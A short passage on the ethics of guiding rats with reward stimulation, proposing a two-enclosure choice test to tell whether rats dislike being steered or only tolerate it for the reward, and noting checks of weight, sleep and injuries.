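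Rats' willingness to repeat guided sessions also doesn't show whether they like the guidance or only the reward. Researchers could let rats choose between two enclosures. In one, a rat would get reward stimulation for following an operator's signals. In the other, it would get the same amount of stimulation at the same times while wandering freely. If rats preferred to wander, that would suggest that the guidance was a burden that the reward had masked. If they showed no preference, they might not mind being guided, but researchers would still need to check their weight, sleep and injuries for harm that the rats could not connect with the signals.
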